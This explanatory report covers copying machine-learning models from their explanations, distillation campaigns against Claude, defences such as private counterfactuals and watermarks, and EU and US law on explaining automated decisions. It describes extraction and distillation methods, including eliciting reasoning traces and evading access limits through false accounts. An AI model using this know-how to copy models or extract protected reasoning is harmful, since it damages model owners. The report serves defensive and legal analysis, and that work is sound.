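Oksuz and colleagues describe only one attack in their survey as demonstrated on commercial services, and it targeted customers' private inputs rather than the model. Luo and colleagues reconstructed these inputs from Shapley explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The attacker first sends their own inputs to the service and learns how they relate to the explanations it returns. The attacker then obtains an explanation produced for someone else and infers that person's data from it. The features that mattered most to the prediction were the easiest to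 recover.

This shows that explanations from commercial services can be precise enough to exploit, but not that anyone could copy the models behind them. A neural network may have millions of weights, far more than the few dozen values a customer's record may contain. The survey describes no theft of a company's model through attributions, gradients or counterfactuals. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the survey covers research papers, and a company that discovered such a theft might not disclose it.

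### Written reasoning as training data

Developers have documented large-scale copying of language models. These models' closest equivalent to an explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. A rival can use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

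Anthropic describes three campaigns against Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it tried to collect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grades for answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision; later, Claude's reasoning traces |
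| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Such attempts give developers a commercial reason to hide their models' raw reasoning or show only a summary. Hiding it offers limited protection, because customers can still ask the model to write a new version, as DeepSeek did. Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect such requests.

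Anthropic has an interest in this account because it competes with all three companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity.

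OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. In September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

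Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations are using the output of leading American models to train domestic rivals in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026).

Anthropic's account does not show how much the rivals learned from the reasoning text beyond what the answers alone would have taught them. Measuring this would require training two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with answers alone and the other with answers and reasoning, and comparing them. Anthropic reports no such comparison. The rivals evidently thought the reasoning useful enough to collect, but they also collected a great deal of other material. According to Anthropic, MiniMax made nearly four fifths of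 the exchanges and was after coding and tool use.

Distillation also produces a different kind of copy from the attacks on gradients and counterfactuals. An attacker cannot use written reasoning to set up equations and solve for the target's weights, because the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. In DeepSeek's case, the reasoning could not be a direct record of that computation, because Claude wrote it after the answer existed. The text can still teach another model how to work through similar problems.

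The resulting model can be highly capable and still have low fidelity. Anthropic expects distilled models to lose many of Claude's safeguards, so they would answer requests that Claude refuses. DeepSeek apparently wanted some differences, since Anthropic believes the company collected the inoffensive replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Anthropic released a new version of Claude while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. The new model's answers were better training data for MiniMax, but an attacker solving for the old model's weights could not have used them.

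## Can a service explain decisions without giving away the model?

An attacker can copy a model from its labels or scores alone, so changing the explanations can at best reduce their marginal leakage to zero. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) sets the same target for lenders, that an explanation should give an attacker little more than no explanation would. Explanations changed to meet this target may give applicants advice that is vaguer, more demanding or ineffective.

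### Withholding explanations

If a service stops explaining its decisions, applicants get no explanation at all, but an attacker can often compute a substitute. Oksuz and colleagues report that in XaMEA, the image attack from *Explanation leaks*, importance maps computed by the attacker provided part of the advantage of the target's own maps.

A home-made map can't contain anything about the target that its predictions didn't already reveal. The attacker is either making better use of answers already collected or paying for more of them. If it takes more answers, withholding the explanation works like a price rise, and the size of the rise depends on what the service withholds:

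| Withheld explanation | What a substitute costs the attacker |
|---|---|
| Gradient for a 32 by 32 colour photograph | About 3,000 scores |
| LIME explanation built from 5,000 altered inputs | 5,000 scores |
| A point on the decision boundary | About 20 labels, though the point is rarely the closest one |
| LIME's default edges | No queries, only a few suitable records |

Withholding raw gradients is an effective way to protect the model, and most applicants lose nothing by it because they couldn't read a list of gradients anyway. Deciding whether to withhold counterfactuals is harder, because they are the explanations applicants can use most easily, but a short list of them is enough to train a good copy of the model.

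### Limiting and monitoring queries

A service can instead limit how many explanations each customer gets, which works best against attacks that need many queries. With a limit of ten per account, the data-free image attack would need 250,000 accounts to make its 2.5 million queries, while the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, which works with 250 queries, would need 25.

A service can monitor queries for suspicious patterns with a detector such as PRADA, but Oksuz and colleagues rate the evidence that detectors and query budgets stop attacks through explanations as only partial or indirect. Some of these attacks should be easy to notice, because the Tree Reconstruction Attack queries the exact centres of boxes and AUTOLYCUS sends long series of records that differ in a single feature.

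DualCF also leaves a pattern, because it submits each counterfactual as a new query. But applicants who follow a lender's advice and reapply do the same, so a lender that blocked such queries would also block the people it had advised. The attack by Aïvodji and colleagues leaves no such pattern, because it uses ordinary records in any order.

### Noise with a guarantee

Adding random noise to an explanation makes it less precise, and differential privacy is the standard way of stating what the noise achieves. It limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one person is missing from $D'$. A randomised computation $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

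$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, including a particular borrower in the data can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that borrower was included.

The guarantee protects the people in the data but doesn't keep the model secret. Suppose the small lender trains its model with enough noise to satisfy the definition, obtains the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −1, and prints all three numbers in a newspaper. The guarantee still holds, because it covers anything the lender later does with the trained model, yet every reader can now copy the model exactly. How well the noise hinders copying has to be measured separately.

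Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed their method for the data and set model reconstruction aside. Like LIME, the method fits a linear formula to the model's answers around one input. The records it uses for the fit may be confidential, so it adds noise at every step of the fitting. With $n$ features and $m$ records, the expected error that the noise causes grows no faster than

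$$\frac{\sqrt{n \log m}}{m\,\varepsilon}$$

so the explanations stay accurate if the service has many more records than features.

Privacy losses add up over repeated queries, and a privacy budget limits their total. To use less of this budget, Patel and colleagues start each new explanation from earlier ones for similar inputs. Once the budget runs out, the service can still produce explanations from those it has already released. This might also slow down someone copying the model, since the later explanations would contain little new information, but the paper doesn't test that.

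### Private counterfactuals against an extraction attack

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, did test noise against copying. Their counterfactuals came from a neural network that had learned from real records to propose realistic changes. For the private version, they added noise to every step of that network's training. The attacker knew nothing about the population, sent up to 1,000 random inputs, and trained the surrogate to match the target's probabilities as well as its labels. Fidelity rose with the number of queries, over these ranges:

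| Dataset | Without counterfactuals | With private counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in financial distress | 57–79% | 60–83% |
| Credit card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% |
| California housing | 59–75% | 59–68% |

The attacker did much better with ordinary counterfactuals. On the borrower data, 50 to 200 queries gave a fidelity of 83% to 87%, compared with 60% to 75% for private counterfactuals. On card fraud, 100 queries with ordinary counterfactuals gave 90%. The noise removed most of this advantage. On the housing data, private counterfactuals gave the attacker lower fidelity than having none, but an attacker who noticed could discard them, train on the original queries and still reach the 75% in the first column.

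Ezzeddine and colleagues state how much noise they added but not the $\varepsilon$ that results, so the strength of the formal guarantee is unknown.

The noise may also have worked by keeping the explanations from supplying realistic data, which would matter only against an attacker who has none. The study measured how poorly each point fitted the real records, using a network trained to reconstruct such records. On the borrower data, the error was 15.6 for the attacker's random inputs, 8.6 for their ordinary counterfactuals and 15.7 for their private ones. Only the ordinary counterfactuals, then, were more like real borrowers than the random inputs were. The housing data showed the same pattern. Realism can't explain everything, because on card fraud the ordinary counterfactuals were hardly more realistic than the random inputs and still helped the attacker a lot. But an attacker who already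 has realistic records might lose less from the noise, and the experiment didn't include one.

The effect on explanation quality was mixed. The table gives the average increase in the score for the desired outcome, and the sum of the changes to all features on the model's own scale.

| Dataset | Score increase, ordinary | Score increase, private | Total change, ordinary | Total change, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
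| Borrowers in financial distress | 0.24 | 0.12 | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.70 | 0.45 | 35.3 | 10.5 |
| California housing | 0.63 | 0.68 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

On the borrower data, the noise halved the average increase in approval score. The applicant in the loan example, who scored 0.27, would reach 0.51 with the average increase from ordinary counterfactuals and get the loan, but would reach only 0.39 with the average from private ones and be refused again. On the housing data, the private counterfactuals were better on both measures, since they required about a quarter of the change and raised the score slightly more. All these averages come from explanations of random inputs, so they are a poor guide to what a real applicant would receive.

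Oksuz and colleagues cite a finding that training the target model itself with differential privacy can also move the decision boundary and make the resulting advice harder for applicants to act on.

### Choosing which counterfactual to give

The program a service uses to generate counterfactuals affects how well an attacker can copy the model. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six generators on the home-equity data, and their comparison also covered ordinary training and random inputs. The ranges below combine the results for ordinary training and clamping.

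| Generator | Real records, 100 queries | Real records, 200 queries | Random inputs, 100 queries | Random inputs, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | 77–80% | 78–82% | 89–90% | 78–85% |
| The other five | 91–95% | 93–96% | 85–93% | 91–95% |

C-CHVAE, which uses a neural network to produce realistic applicants, is the only generator that clearly hindered the attacker on real records. On random inputs, it made no difference at first, but the copy got worse as the attacker collected more counterfactuals. An attacker who noticed this could discard the counterfactuals and train on the labels. Dissanayake and Dutta did not include a label-only attacker in this comparison, so labels alone might give more or less than 82%.

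Distance from the decision boundary doesn't seem to protect the model. Of the five generators that often overshoot the boundary, four still allowed fidelities above 90% on real records. One of these four returns the most similar approved customer, and it allowed 93% to 96%. C-CHVAE, the fifth, may differ because its artificial customers resemble typical approved customers more than they resemble the person asking, which would make them less informative about the boundary near that person, but nobody has tested this.

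A distant counterfactual can serve an applicant badly. The refused loan applicant, with income 1 and debt 2, needs only an income of 1.4 and a debt of 1.8. If the lender instead described a customer with income 3 and debt 1, whose approval score is 0.98, the advice would work, but the applicant would have to triple their income and halve their debt. Many people would give up on a loan that was within reach. A modest safety margin requires much smaller changes, but it hardly hinders an attacker who knows its size.

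The changes C-CHVAE suggests aren't always larger than those from other generators. Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, ran both C-CHVAE and DiCE on several datasets. C-CHVAE's average total change was 6.9 on business loans, compared with 9.0 for DiCE, and 4.4 on credit cards, compared with 4.0. A lender might therefore get some protection from C-CHVAE without making its advice more demanding, but the evidence for that protection comes from one dataset.

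### Explanations that are true of fewer people

Zhong and colleagues study models made of rules, such as "refuse anyone with an income below $5,000". Quoting the rule in a refusal letter would be honest, but it would reveal to an attacker the decision for everyone with such an income. Their method, Faithful Defense, adds facts about the applicant to the explanation, as in "income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under". The explanation is still true, because everyone who fits the longer description is refused, but it covers fewer people.

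The service chooses the additions so that as few people as possible fit the resulting explanation. Suppose 400 people in its data have incomes below $5,000. For a refused applicant of 19 who rents and has no savings, the service first adds whichever fact about the applicant excludes the most of those 400, then whichever excludes the most of those who remain, up to a fixed number of additions. This usually takes less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the service repeats it, which reveals nothing new.

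Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with up to 2,000 queries and at most three added facts. Their attackers used the explanations both to choose queries and to build copies of the model. Each copy predicted a refusal for anyone who matched an explanation and used a model trained on the labels for everyone else. On two datasets, the copies usually made more errors with this method than when the service quoted the full rule or added facts at random. On the third, the difference was less clear. In some tests the attackers did about as well as they did without explanations, which is the most a defence of this kind can achieve.

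Against an attacker who changed one feature at a time, LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better than Faithful Defense after the first thousand queries. But LIME's explanations were often false. On one dataset, almost 20% of the applicants the model would approve matched a LIME explanation for a refusal. The figure for Faithful Defense was zero, which its design guarantees.

A true explanation can still mislead. A lender might tell an applicant that it refused them because their income is below $5,000 and they are 20 or under, even though age had no effect on the decision. The applicant may then wait until they turn 21, apply again, and get another refusal. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that other reasons may exist, but that doesn't tell the applicant which of the listed facts were irrelevant.

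An attacker who can invent applicants could find out which parts of an explanation are padding. The attacker changes the age to 21 and queries again, and if the answer is still a refusal, age was probably padding. Each explanation has at most three additions, so this takes only a few queries. The attackers in the main experiments did send queries just outside each explanation, but they built the explanations into their copy without removing the padding. A real applicant would have to apply several times to run the same test. Faithful Defense might therefore hinder the people it is meant to inform more than an attacker who knows how it works.

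### Watermarks that expose a copy

Guo and colleagues accept that an attacker may succeed in copying the model, so they try to make the copy recognisable. Their method, CFMark, shifts each counterfactual slightly before the service releases it. The shifts are designed to make a surrogate trained on the shifted points more confident about them than about the originals, which only the owner has. To test a suspect model, the owner queries it with both versions of many counterfactuals and compares the average scores. If the shifted versions score higher by more than a set margin and the difference is statistically significant, the owner concludes that the suspect was trained on the service's explanations.

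The test of CFMark covered 1,800 surrogates, two thirds of them trained on watermarked counterfactuals and the rest on labelled queries alone. The average F1 score was about 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged surrogates that were trained on watermarked counterfactuals with the share of all such surrogates that the method flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. Because two thirds of the surrogates were trained on watermarked counterfactuals, a detector that flagged every surrogate would score 0.8. CFMark did well with DiCE, averaging 0.95, but with C-CHVAE it averaged 0.80, no better than flagging everything. On credit-card data with C-CHVAE, it scored only 0.52.

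False accusations are the main danger. In one test by Guo and colleagues, the method wrongly flagged 48 of 50 innocent surrogates. It flagged none once they added, at full strength, a term that penalises shifts which raise any model's confidence. All the innocent models in these tests were copies of the target made without counterfactuals. A lender would more likely need to tell a thief from a competitor that had trained a model on its own customers' data, and the tests didn't include such a competitor.

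On average, the watermark made the counterfactuals only slightly less useful to applicants. They became 1.6% more distant, and the share that reversed the decision fell by 1.3%. The worst case was C-CHVAE on the home-equity data, where that share fell from 100% to 94%, so six in a hundred applicants who followed the lender's advice would be refused again.

The watermark survived attempts to remove it from a finished copy. Further training hardly affected detection. Deleting about 60% of each copy's weights made the copies agree with the target less often, but the method still detected more than three quarters of them. The removal tests didn't cover simpler steps that an attacker who expected a watermark could try, such as rounding the counterfactuals or adding random shifts to them before training a copy.

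Even a perfect watermark would help only after the theft. The owner must find the copy and get probabilities from it, and a thief who uses the copy privately or returns only labels doesn't provide them. CFMark is most useful against someone who sells the copy through an open service.

### Comparing protection with quality

No published result shows how much explanation quality a service has to give up for a given amount of protection, because each paper measures quality differently. Guo and colleagues measure how many counterfactuals work and how far they are from the original input. Patel and colleagues measure how much worse the private explanation fits the model's answers than the best possible explanation does. Zhong and colleagues limit the explanation's length and check it for false statements, so an explanation padded with irrelevant facts would still get a perfect score.

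The same number can count for or against a method. Ezzeddine and colleagues define a small total change as a sign of a good counterfactual, but when the noise reduces the total change, they conclude that the advice has become less useful. They also treat the poor realism of the private counterfactuals as a success because an attacker who sends random inputs then learns less about the population, although unrealistic advice is a failure for an applicant.

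None of these papers tested the explanations on people. A lender could measure how useful they are to applicants more directly by taking real refused applicants and calculating how many would be approved after following the advice, and how much larger the advised change is than the smallest sufficient one. It could then compare noise, a different generator and a watermark on the same applicants, alongside the fidelity that an attacker reaches under each.

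### Attackers who know about the defence

Measurements of protection have a similar weakness. Oksuz and colleagues list twelve defences, but only three both change the explanation and have been tested against an extraction attack: private counterfactuals, Faithful Defense, and perturbed image explanations, which barely affected the attack. Others have good results against different threats. DeepLeak, a 2026 defence that clips, masks and adds noise to explanations, reduced leakage about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, but it has no reported test against extraction.

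They also point out that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who doesn't adjust to them. For example, if a service adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can send the same query 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to about a tenth. The service can prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it. Ezzeddine and colleagues avoid the problem by adding noise while the generator is training, so the noise doesn't change between queries.

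No defence published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested against an extraction attacker who knew exactly how it worked and could choose the best response. Faithful Defense comes closest, since it was tested against attackers who used the explanations in several ways. An attacker may do best to bypass the defence. MemGuard, an older method, alters a model's scores to hide who was in its training data, but doesn't change the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks using those explanations still distinguished members from non-members with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5.

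## Must a company explain a decision if that exposes its model?

The law requires companies to explain many decisions about people, so a company can't always protect its model by explaining nothing. In the European Union, the main duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

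Recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, mentions a right to an explanation. But Recital 63 says that access to information should not harm trade secrets, though this is no reason to refuse all information. Courts use recitals as guidance, but recitals don't create duties of their own, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court answered that question in February 2025.

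### A refusal over €10 a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the scoring company to explain the logic it had used.

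The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from adding to what it had already told CK. It had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It lost in October 2019, and that ruling became final. CK then applied to the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling. The city refused because it considered that the company had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK challenged the refusal, and the Vienna court hearing her case asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

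The information CK had received by then, including a score, also conflicted with the refusal. It showed her to have very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The scoring company had the duty to explain, even though the operator had made the final decision, because of an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In that case, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the agency's client relies heavily on it.

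### An explanation without the formula

The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. A rival with this information would have little need for an extraction attack, because the formula and the intervals would reveal most of the model and the other scores might help fill in the rest.

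The Court of Justice found that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, and that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this requirement. The company must still provide an explanation even if its model is complex.

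The Court therefore rejected the formula because it would not help CK, and only later considered the company's interest in secrecy. Its objection to complex formulas would hardly apply to the small lender's rule, $2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} - 1$, which would fit in a refusal letter and which many applicants could follow. The lender would have to rely on its trade secret to keep the rule secret.

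The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court does not call it one. The Court did not require companies to give such an explanation, or to identify the smallest change that would work or offer several alternatives. A company could say that an income about a third higher would have been enough, which gives an attacker much less information than an exact point on the decision boundary.

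The Court's suggestion will probably have influence outside Austria, since such a ruling also binds courts in other member states that face a similar issue (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It leads companies away from disclosures that would reveal the whole model at once, but towards the kind of explanation that let Aïvodji and colleagues make good copies of models from 250 queries.

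### Who decides what stays secret

Dun & Bradstreet had decided for itself that its trade secret outweighed CK's right. The Court of Justice ruled that companies may not make that decision themselves. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides whether the person receives all or only part of it. Staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so the company can make its case without publishing the model.

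Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

The company must also have a trade secret. Under EU law, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that returns exact gradients to anyone with an account might struggle to meet the last condition.

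### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions. The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, apart from one category. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

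The law firm Cobalt says creditworthiness assessment is on the list of uses, so the right under Article 86 could cover decisions by a loan officer who follows a model's recommendation. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same one. Article 86 refers to the main elements of the decision but does not mention the model's logic, so an explanation under it might reveal less than one under the GDPR.

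It isn't clear whether anyone can use this right yet. Before the law changed, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* listed the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the requirements for Annex III systems moving to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date has not formally changed.

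A lender could still argue that the right has no effect before December 2027. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so arguably no system counts as high-risk until then. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are already in use when those sections take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that keeps an old model unchanged might therefore never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. The GDPR would still require an explanation if those decisions were fully automated.

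### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether or not they use a model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B requires that statement to give the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

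Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be the real ones, and it can't leave out a principal reason even if that reason would puzzle the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short or saying what length would have been enough. The regulation therefore seldom forces a lender to choose between explaining a decision and keeping its model secret. As the earlier count of possible lists showed, a few standard reasons contain very little information about a model's weights.

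Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just qualified. For example, the small lender refused the applicant with income 1 and debt 2. Suppose all applicants average income 2 and debt 1, while those who just qualified average income 1.2 and debt 1.4.

| Comparison group | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt | First reason in the letter |
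|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 1 | Income |
| Applicants who just qualified | 0.4 | 0.6 | Debt |

Both rows use the same model and applicant, but the main reason differs. The first row is the SHAP explanation from the earlier example without its minus signs, so printing these numbers would allow the same attack. Printing only the names of the factors prevents that attack, but then applicants can't see how much each factor mattered.

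The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders cannot use a model so opaque that they are unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in May 2025 alone. The duty to give specific reasons would survive the withdrawal of these circulars, because they only interpret the law.

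### Do counterfactuals keep the model closed?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, when it was doubtful that the GDPR required companies to explain individual decisions. They wanted a kind of explanation that companies would have little reason to resist. A counterfactual describes only how the model's output depends on a few variables near one person's data. It contains no formula and no other person's records, so a company would find it harder to refuse to provide one on grounds of trade secrecy.

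Wang and colleagues describe researchers as divided over this claim. They accept that a single counterfactual reveals little, but argue that an attacker who collects enough of them can copy the model. Aïvodji and colleagues add that explanations reveal more about the model as they become more useful to recipients, for instance when they are more realistic or offer a choice of changes. Their experiments support this for explanations that offer a choice. The evidence on realism is mixed, because the only generator that clearly hindered copying in Dissanayake and Dutta's tests was designed to produce realistic applicants.

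Much of the disagreement arises because Wachter and colleagues were thinking of a letter to one applicant, while the extraction papers consider hundreds of answers to one attacker. Both can be right for most models. Suppose a credit-scoring company uses ten factors, divides each into five intervals and gives points for each interval. Its model then has 40 cut-offs and 50 point values. A letter telling someone they would have qualified with three years at their address instead of one reveals at most one of the cut-offs and a rough limit on the points involved.

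A linear model with unrestricted numerical features is the exception, because one exact, closest counterfactual can reveal its whole decision boundary. For these models, the claim fails even for a single letter. But the law doesn't require such precision, so a lender can avoid the problem by rounding.

The law also requires far less than the service that most of the experiments assume. The GDPR right covers a real person's own data, so a company doesn't have to explain decisions about applicants whom an attacker has invented. According to Recital 63, people should be able to use their right of access at reasonable intervals, and the GDPR lets companies charge for or refuse clearly excessive requests. DualCF needs explanations of favourable decisions, which Wang and colleagues admit are uncommon. The GDPR doesn't require a company to sell unlimited counterfactuals through an online service,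 so a company that does so has taken the risk by commercial choice.

Pooling is harder to dismiss, because everyone who contributes may be using their own right. In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA asked the public to request their records from the credit agency SCHUFA and donate them, so that volunteers could investigate how it calculated its scores and check them for unfairness. Thousands of people did. The project didn't recover the formula, but the records were ordinary credit reports and contained no counterfactuals. A rival could use the same method to copy the scores.

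The procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet case doesn't deal well with this risk. An authority weighs one person's request against the company's secret, and a single letter will usually look harmless. But the authority could approve 250 letters, each for good reasons, that together make a copy possible. The judgment doesn't discuss this combined effect. A company worried about it could run an extraction attack on its own model, with and without the proposed explanations, and show the authority the difference. That would be much better evidence than a general claim that explanations are dangerous.

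### How much the company can choose

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan examined a different weakness in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). When an explanation mentions only a few features, someone has to choose them, usually the company. The choice rests on assumptions that may be false, for example that a change in a feature corresponds to something the person can do, that this change will not affect the rest of their life, and that the model will be the same when they apply again.

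The company also has to compare different kinds of change. The small lender can truthfully tell the refused applicant to reach income 1.4 and debt 1.8, or income 1.5 with the same debt. It can't tell from its data whether this applicant would find it easier to earn more or to repay a debt. A lender could also choose the advice that suits its own business, such as moving other debts to one of its own products, and the applicant couldn't know that an easier option existed.

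This discretion makes it easier to keep a model secret. A lender can pick the explanation that reveals least, and outsiders can't distinguish that choice from an honest judgement about what would help. Withholding detail is easier to defend in law than adding facts that had no effect on the decision. Faithful Defense, which adds irrelevant facts about applicants to a true rule, would be hard to reconcile with either legal system. If a lender gave age as a reason when age had made no difference, it would not be describing the principles it "actually applied", as the Court of Justice requires, or giving the principal reasons, as Regulation B requires.

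### Is it unlawful to copy a model by querying it?

Trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, people may observe, study or test something that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid duty not to. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act also excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of obtaining a secret. A customer who pays for a model's answers, breaks no agreement and deduces the model from those answers therefore has a good defence.

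A service's contract often bars customers from reverse engineering its model, and may also bar them from using its answers to build a competitor. In the EU, copying a model in breach of a valid term of this kind can count as unlawfully acquiring a trade secret. EU software law protects people who study how their own copy of a program works, whatever their contract says, but customers of an online service have no copy. In the United States, breaking such a term is a breach of contract, but it is less certain that the breach also makes reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

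Deception weakens the attacker's position further, because American law counts misrepresentation as an improper means. An attacker who opens accounts under false names, as in the campaigns Anthropic described, can't easily claim to be an ordinary customer.

The scale of the copying may also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a company offered free life insurance quotes on a website, and its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A US appeals court held in 2020 that this could be misappropriation of a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, because the program had collected far more quotes than any person could by hand. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated a trade secret.

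The reasoning in that case resembles the argument in the extraction papers that individually harmless answers can together expose a secret. But the secret there was a database, and the competitors took much of its contents. A data-free attack with millions of automated queries looks somewhat similar, but an attack with 250 counterfactuals doesn't, because one person could collect that many in a few days. The most efficient attacks may therefore be the hardest to challenge on grounds of scale, even though they copy the model just as well.

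No court appears to have ruled on a case in which someone rebuilt a model from its explanations. The hardest case would be a pooled attack, in which a website combines applicants' letters into a rival model. The applicants may never have agreed to keep their letters private, and the EU directive treats disclosures required by law as lawful, but it is uncertain whether this also protects the website. Until courts decide, lenders would be unwise to rely on trade secret law to protect a model whose explanations reveal too much.

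### Secrecy against the people affected

Critics of trade secrecy think companies and courts already give it too much weight. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, although the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its method secret. Loomis could check the answers used to produce the score but not how the tool weighed them. The court let judges keep using such scores as long as they received written warnings about the scores' limitations. Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants, since a court can order the defence not to pass the information on.

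In CK's case, the company claimed secrecy for years while the little it had disclosed suggested that her credit was good and its assessment suggested that it was bad. There may have been an innocent explanation, such as two different scores for two purposes, but CK could not tell this from an error. The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the difference.

Owners reply that a company can't take back a secret once it is disclosed. If an applicant posts a formula online, a rival can use it without having paid anything towards its development. Owners add that applicants who know the exact rules can game them, and that most people want a reason for the decision, not the means to reproduce it. The extraction experiments support part of this reply, because they show that giving out many precise explanations does put a model at risk. They give much less support to a company that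 refuses to give one person a plain account of one decision. A company with a real secret can also show it to an authority in confidence.

In 2017, a federal court in Texas suggested another solution. Houston's school district had been using scores from a private company's secret algorithm in decisions about dismissing teachers, who could not check whether their scores were right. The judge let the teachers' claim proceed, but thought that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was for the district to stop using the scores for these decisions, not for the company to publish its algorithm. The American consumer bureau's 2022 circular rested on a similar principle, that lenders should not use a model to refuse people if they cannot explain its refusals.
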